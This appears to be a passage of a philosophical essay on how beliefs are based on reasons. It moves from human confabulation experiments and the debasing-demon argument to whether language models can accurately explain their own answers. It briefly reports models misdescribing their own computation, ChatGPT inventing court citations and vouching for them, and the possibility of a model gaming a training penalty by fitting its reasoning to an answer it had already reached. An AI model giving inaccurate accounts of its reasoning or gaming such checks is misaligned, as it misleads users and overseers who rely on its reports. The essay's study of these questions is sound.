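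The correlations in the table compare group averages for only five facts, so they can't show whether an individual reader knew that a fact had affected her more than it affected others. Critics who reanalysed the study argued that it had used the wrong statistical tests and that readers did have some access to their own mental processes. Peter White, who reviewed the debate after ten years, thought the original claim was untestable because nobody could say how far introspection had contributed to a given report.

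A more important doubt for the study of basing is whether these influences were reasons at all. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers may habitually hold off choosing the first things they see. Suppose this habit made the last pair of stockings seem more finely knitted, and a shopper judged that pair the best because of how the knit seemed to her. If she mentions the knit, she reports her basis correctly, even though she doesn't know why it seemed finer. Similarly, So-Hyun might not realise that Adede's remark had jogged her memory about dogs.

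This doesn't work so well for a study in which students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. He was warm in one version and cold in the other, and most of those who saw the cold version found his accent, looks and mannerisms irritating. They said these things had made them like him less, and strongly denied that their dislike of him had affected how they judged his accent. Comparing the two versions shows that the influence ran the other way. A student could cite either attitude as a reason for the other, so the students seem to have been mistaken about which attitude was based on which.

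### Explaining a choice one didn't make

It is hard to tell an invented explanation from a genuine one without a clear example of each to compare. To get clear examples of invented explanations, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, had people explain choices they had never made. Participants saw two photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive. On some trials the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, then asked participants why they had chosen the face they had actually rejected.

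In the team's first experiment, participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. In a follow-up, 80 participants each saw 15 pairs of faces and had four seconds to choose one from each pair. They explained six of their choices, and the experimenter had swapped the photographs for three of those. They noticed 27.5% of the swaps. After one swap, a participant said that there was "much more spark in her eyes", though the participant had preferred the other woman.

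In the first experiment, independent raters found explanations of swapped choices just as emotional, specific and certain as explanations of ordinary choices. In the follow-up, Johansson and colleagues compared 163 explanations of swapped choices with 228 ordinary ones, using word counts and a computer analysis of meaning, and found very few differences.

This suggests that ordinary explanations might be invented in the same way, but it doesn't prove it. A participant who likes big eyes may mention them both after a swap and when explaining a choice she really did make because of them. The two explanations would be alike, but only the first would be wrong about why she chose. Participants also had no reason to suspect a trick, so they may have just described the face they were looking at. And people may know more about why they took a job than about why they preferred one stranger's face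 after four seconds.

### A demon that tampers only with the basis

These experiments concern particular mistakes, but Schaffer (2010), in *The debasing demon*, imagines a demon that could make a person wrong about the basis of any belief. The demon can leave her beliefs true and her reasons good. It might make her believe out of wishful thinking that she has hands, while giving her the impression that she believes it because she sees them. It could give even her belief that she exists a bad basis in this way. Descartes' demon, which makes beliefs false, can't make that belief false, since she must exist to be deceived.

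Schaffer's argument has three premises:

1. Knowledge requires a belief properly based on the evidence.
2. Any belief can arise on an improper basis.
3. When one does, it can always seem to the person later that she based it properly.

The possibility of a debasing demon shows that nobody knows anything only if we can't rule the demon out and knowledge requires us to. Several critics accept that the demon is possible but reject the sceptical conclusion. Bondy and Carter, in *The Basing Relation and the Impossibility of the Debasing Demon*, argue that the demon is impossible.

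In one thought experiment, a demon makes a woman hold a belief for a bad reason and later makes her think she holds it for a good one. For her to be mistaken, her belief must still rest only on the bad reason. But if judging a reason to be good is sufficient for basing, her belief now rests on the good reason. If the judgement is only necessary, her belief no longer rests on the bad reason, because she doesn't regard that reason as good. On Turri's causal theory, the bad reason was never her basis, because the demon, rather than her own habit of thought, connected it to her belief.

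In *The Basis of Debasing Scepticism*, Cunningham replies that the demon doesn't need to supply a bad reason. The believer's belief could come from prejudice or wishful thinking and have no basis, yet seem to her to have a good one. Turri's theory then makes the demon's task easier, since any cause that bypasses her habits of thought leaves her belief without a basis.

The demon could also use a bad habit that its victim already has. Suppose Bobby trusts fortune cookies, and one convinces him that he will see his friend. He also has a letter in which the friend promises to visit. The demon stops the letter from influencing him but makes him think that his belief is based on it. The cookie led to the belief through Bobby's own habit, so on Turri's theory the belief is based on the cookie, and Bobby is wrong about this. Causal theories therefore seem to allow that a demon could deceive someone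 about what a belief is based on.

Bondy and Carter have a stronger case if a judgement is enough for basing. But Cunningham argues that any plausible theory of this kind must make an exception for self-deception. Prejudiced people often cite a consideration they sincerely think decisive, even though their belief isn't based on it. If the theory makes an exception for them, it should also make one for the demon's victims.

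Bondy and Carter also propose that *sincerely declaring* a reason helps determine what a belief is based on. They follow Leite in pointing out that most doxastic theories, like causal ones, deny this, because judging that a reason is good differs from putting it forward as one's own. In the version of their proposal that is easiest to accept, a sincere declaration is sufficient for basing, and other facts determine the basis when a person has declared nothing. This version allows toddlers and animals to have reasons, but it also implies that the demon's victim gives her belief a good basis as soon as she sincerely declares a good reason.

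Their main argument, adapted from Leite, is that someone who declares her reasons takes on a commitment and isn't just offering a hypothesis about her own mind. She does take on a commitment, but she may also be offering a hypothesis. A witness who swears that a car was red also makes herself answerable for what she says, and she can still be wrong about the color.

### Whether a model's explanation is only more output

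*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that when a user asks a model to explain its answer, the model produces the explanation by running again. A true explanation of the mechanism would draw on the training data, weights or activations involved. If the model can't access these while writing, its explanation can't reflect them. Sarkar says that asking for the answer and explanation together doesn't help, because the explanation still has no connection to the mechanism. He calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

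He is right that the explanation comes from another run, but it may still be accurate. The same weights produce both the answer and the explanation, so a lasting feature of the network could affect both. In the standard design, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so when the model continues the conversation, it recomputes the activations behind its answer or retrieves them from storage. It can then use some of them to produce the explanation. Experiments are needed to find out whether models use this information to report on themselves.

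Sarkar's example of the harm is a case in which New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real, and it replied that the decision was real and appeared in legal databases. But he was asking whether the decision existed, not how ChatGPT had arrived at the citation. Searching the databases would have answered his question, but a perfect account of the model's activations might not have. The example shows the danger of trusting a confident reply, but it doesn't show much about self-explanation.

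*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* takes explaining an answer to mean justifying its content, and objects that people don't report their neural activity either. Sarkar partly agrees, noting that people seldom explain themselves in terms of neurons and that someone who gets a spreadsheet formula from a model mostly needs to know what the formula does.

The comparison with people is partly fair. Wilson and Dunn conclude in *Self-Knowledge*, a later review, that people fail to know themselves more often because much of the mind is inaccessible to consciousness than because they push thoughts away. However, an accurate answer wouldn't have required the shoppers to describe their neurons. They could see where each pair of stockings lay and could easily have mentioned it, but they didn't know it had affected their choice. Similarly, a user who asks why a model chose option A may want to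 know whether the professor's note or the facts about temple mounds led the model to A. A good argument for A doesn't tell her that, but the model could tell her without listing its activations.

### Comparing a model's report with a guess

In Anthropic's study, Claude 3.5 Haiku reported that it had added 36 and 59 by the school method of carrying the 1, though it had used a different method. Nisbett and Wilson would predict this mistake, because the school method is the culture's standard account of how people add, and a person who knew nothing about the model would have guessed the same. Even if the model had carried the 1, its report would not have met their standard for awareness, because it would have been no more accurate than that guess.

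Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options such as flats, loans and holidays. They set the importance of each feature at random, so that the models could not later report it correctly by guessing. In choosing a flat, for example, natural light might count for much more than quiet. When asked how much each feature counted, the models gave reports that broadly matched the amounts set in training. Further training in giving such reports made the reports more accurate, even about decisions that the models had not learned to make in this way.

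An observer couldn't have worked out random amounts from what people usually want in a flat, so this is good evidence that a model can report something about how it makes decisions. It also counts against Sarkar's claim, since these reports too came from another run of the model.

But knowing how much light counts in general is different from knowing what led to a particular choice. Nisbett and Wilson found that stockbrokers and clinical psychologists could also report with some accuracy how they weighed evidence. They attributed this to formal rules the professionals had learned, not to introspection. Training might likewise have given the models both a way of choosing and separate knowledge about it. Researchers could test this by finding the activations that make light count for so much, changing them, and seeing whether the choices and the reports change together.

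### Drawing the answer and the explanation from one source

In *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025) tried to make explanations accurate by design. They trained five models on tasks with a known procedure. In one task, the model had to assign a point to class 0 or class 1 by following a decision tree, a series of up to seven comparisons in which each result determines the next comparison. The models learned both to state the class and to explain it step by step. The researchers obtained the answer and the explanation in separate runs so that neither could affect the other.

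The explanations reached the correct class 97.5% to 99.5% of the time, depending on the model. The direct answers were correct 45% to 52% of the time, which is about chance. So the models could describe the right procedure almost perfectly without using it to answer, and their explanations were a poor guide to their answers.

In a second version, the model first wrote a short code that recorded the result of each comparison and the final class. It was then told to answer in one run and to explain in another, given the same code both times. The answer and the explanation gave the same class in at least 99.5% of cases. The answers were correct 71.5% to 87.5% of the time, and the accuracy of the explanations fell to the same level. Because the explanations now contained the mistakes that had led to the wrong answers, they described the models' answers more accurately, though they described the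 decision tree less accurately.

Agreement about the class doesn't show that the answer and the explanation share a basis, so Cahlik and colleagues also changed the results recorded in the code of one model, Llama 3 8B. Almost all the changes carried over into both. This is good evidence that both depend on the code, though perhaps on different parts of it. The code ends with the class, so the model could answer by copying the last entry, while its explanation goes through all the earlier ones. To test whether the comparisons led the model to the class, a researcher would have to change an early entry and let the model write the rest of the code.

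The method has been tried only on small artificial tasks, including a made-up procedure for approving mortgages. Cahlik and colleagues suggest extending it to ordinary chains of thought, and penalizing models during training whenever their answer, explanation and reasoning disagree. However, a model could also avoid the penalty by adjusting its reasoning to fit an answer it had already reached.

### What a false report implies

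Suppose Barry sincerely tells a friend that he expects an A because of his exam results, though only hope sustains his belief. On a causal theory his report is false, and making the report changes the basis of his belief only if it changes what sustains the belief. On the purest doxastic theory his report is true, provided he judges that the results support his belief. Telling his friend doesn't affect the basis of his belief on this theory, since he could have made that judgement silently weeks before.

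Theories that combine causes and judgements differ on whether Barry's report is true. On Ye's theory, it is true only if his judgement makes the results cause his belief. On Korcz's theory, it can be true even if the results have never influenced his belief, as long as the results and the belief together explain why he makes the judgement.

A causal theorist can accept the stockings experiment without changing her theory. She has to admit only that people know less about their reasons than they think, and they may still be right when the true cause is obvious, as the readers were about intelligence. A defender of the purest doxastic theory can say that a shopper who takes a fine knit to be a sign of quality bases her belief on the knit, and so knows her reason. But all four pairs had the same knit, so this reason can't explain why she thought one of them the best. The defender preserves the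 shopper's knowledge of her reasons by accepting that they explain very little about what she believes, which seems to me worse than admitting that she was wrong.

It also matters which moment the report is about. The participant who praised the spark in a woman's eyes had not chosen that woman, so no later judgement can make the spark the reason for the participant's choice. But the participant may now believe that this woman is the more attractive one, and causal and doxastic theorists could agree that this new belief is based on the woman's eyes.

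As with the participant's choice, nothing a model writes later can change how it first produced its answer. But the model may go on defending the answer, and its explanation is now part of the text it reads. Suppose a professor's note led a model to answer "Hohokam", and the model later defends the answer by claiming that the Hohokam built temple mounds. A researcher could delete the note, show the model that this claim is false, and ask again. As a control, she should also delete the note without correcting the claim. If the model keeps its answer in the control but gives it up when she corrects the claim, the explanation now sustains an answer it didn't produce. A causal theorist could then say that the answer has acquired a new basis.

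If the model gives up its answer as soon as the note is gone, the explanation wasn't sustaining the answer. A defender of the purest doxastic theory could still say that the answer had been based on the mounds, but only if the model had *judged* that they supported it. We normally take a person's word that they made such a judgement. With a model, the explanation may be the only sign of one, and we don't yet know whether the explanation is true. The researcher could get better evidence by starting a fresh conversation, describing an invented people who built temple mounds, and asking how they lived. If the model treats the mounds as a clue there too, it has at least some standing tendency to count them as evidence.
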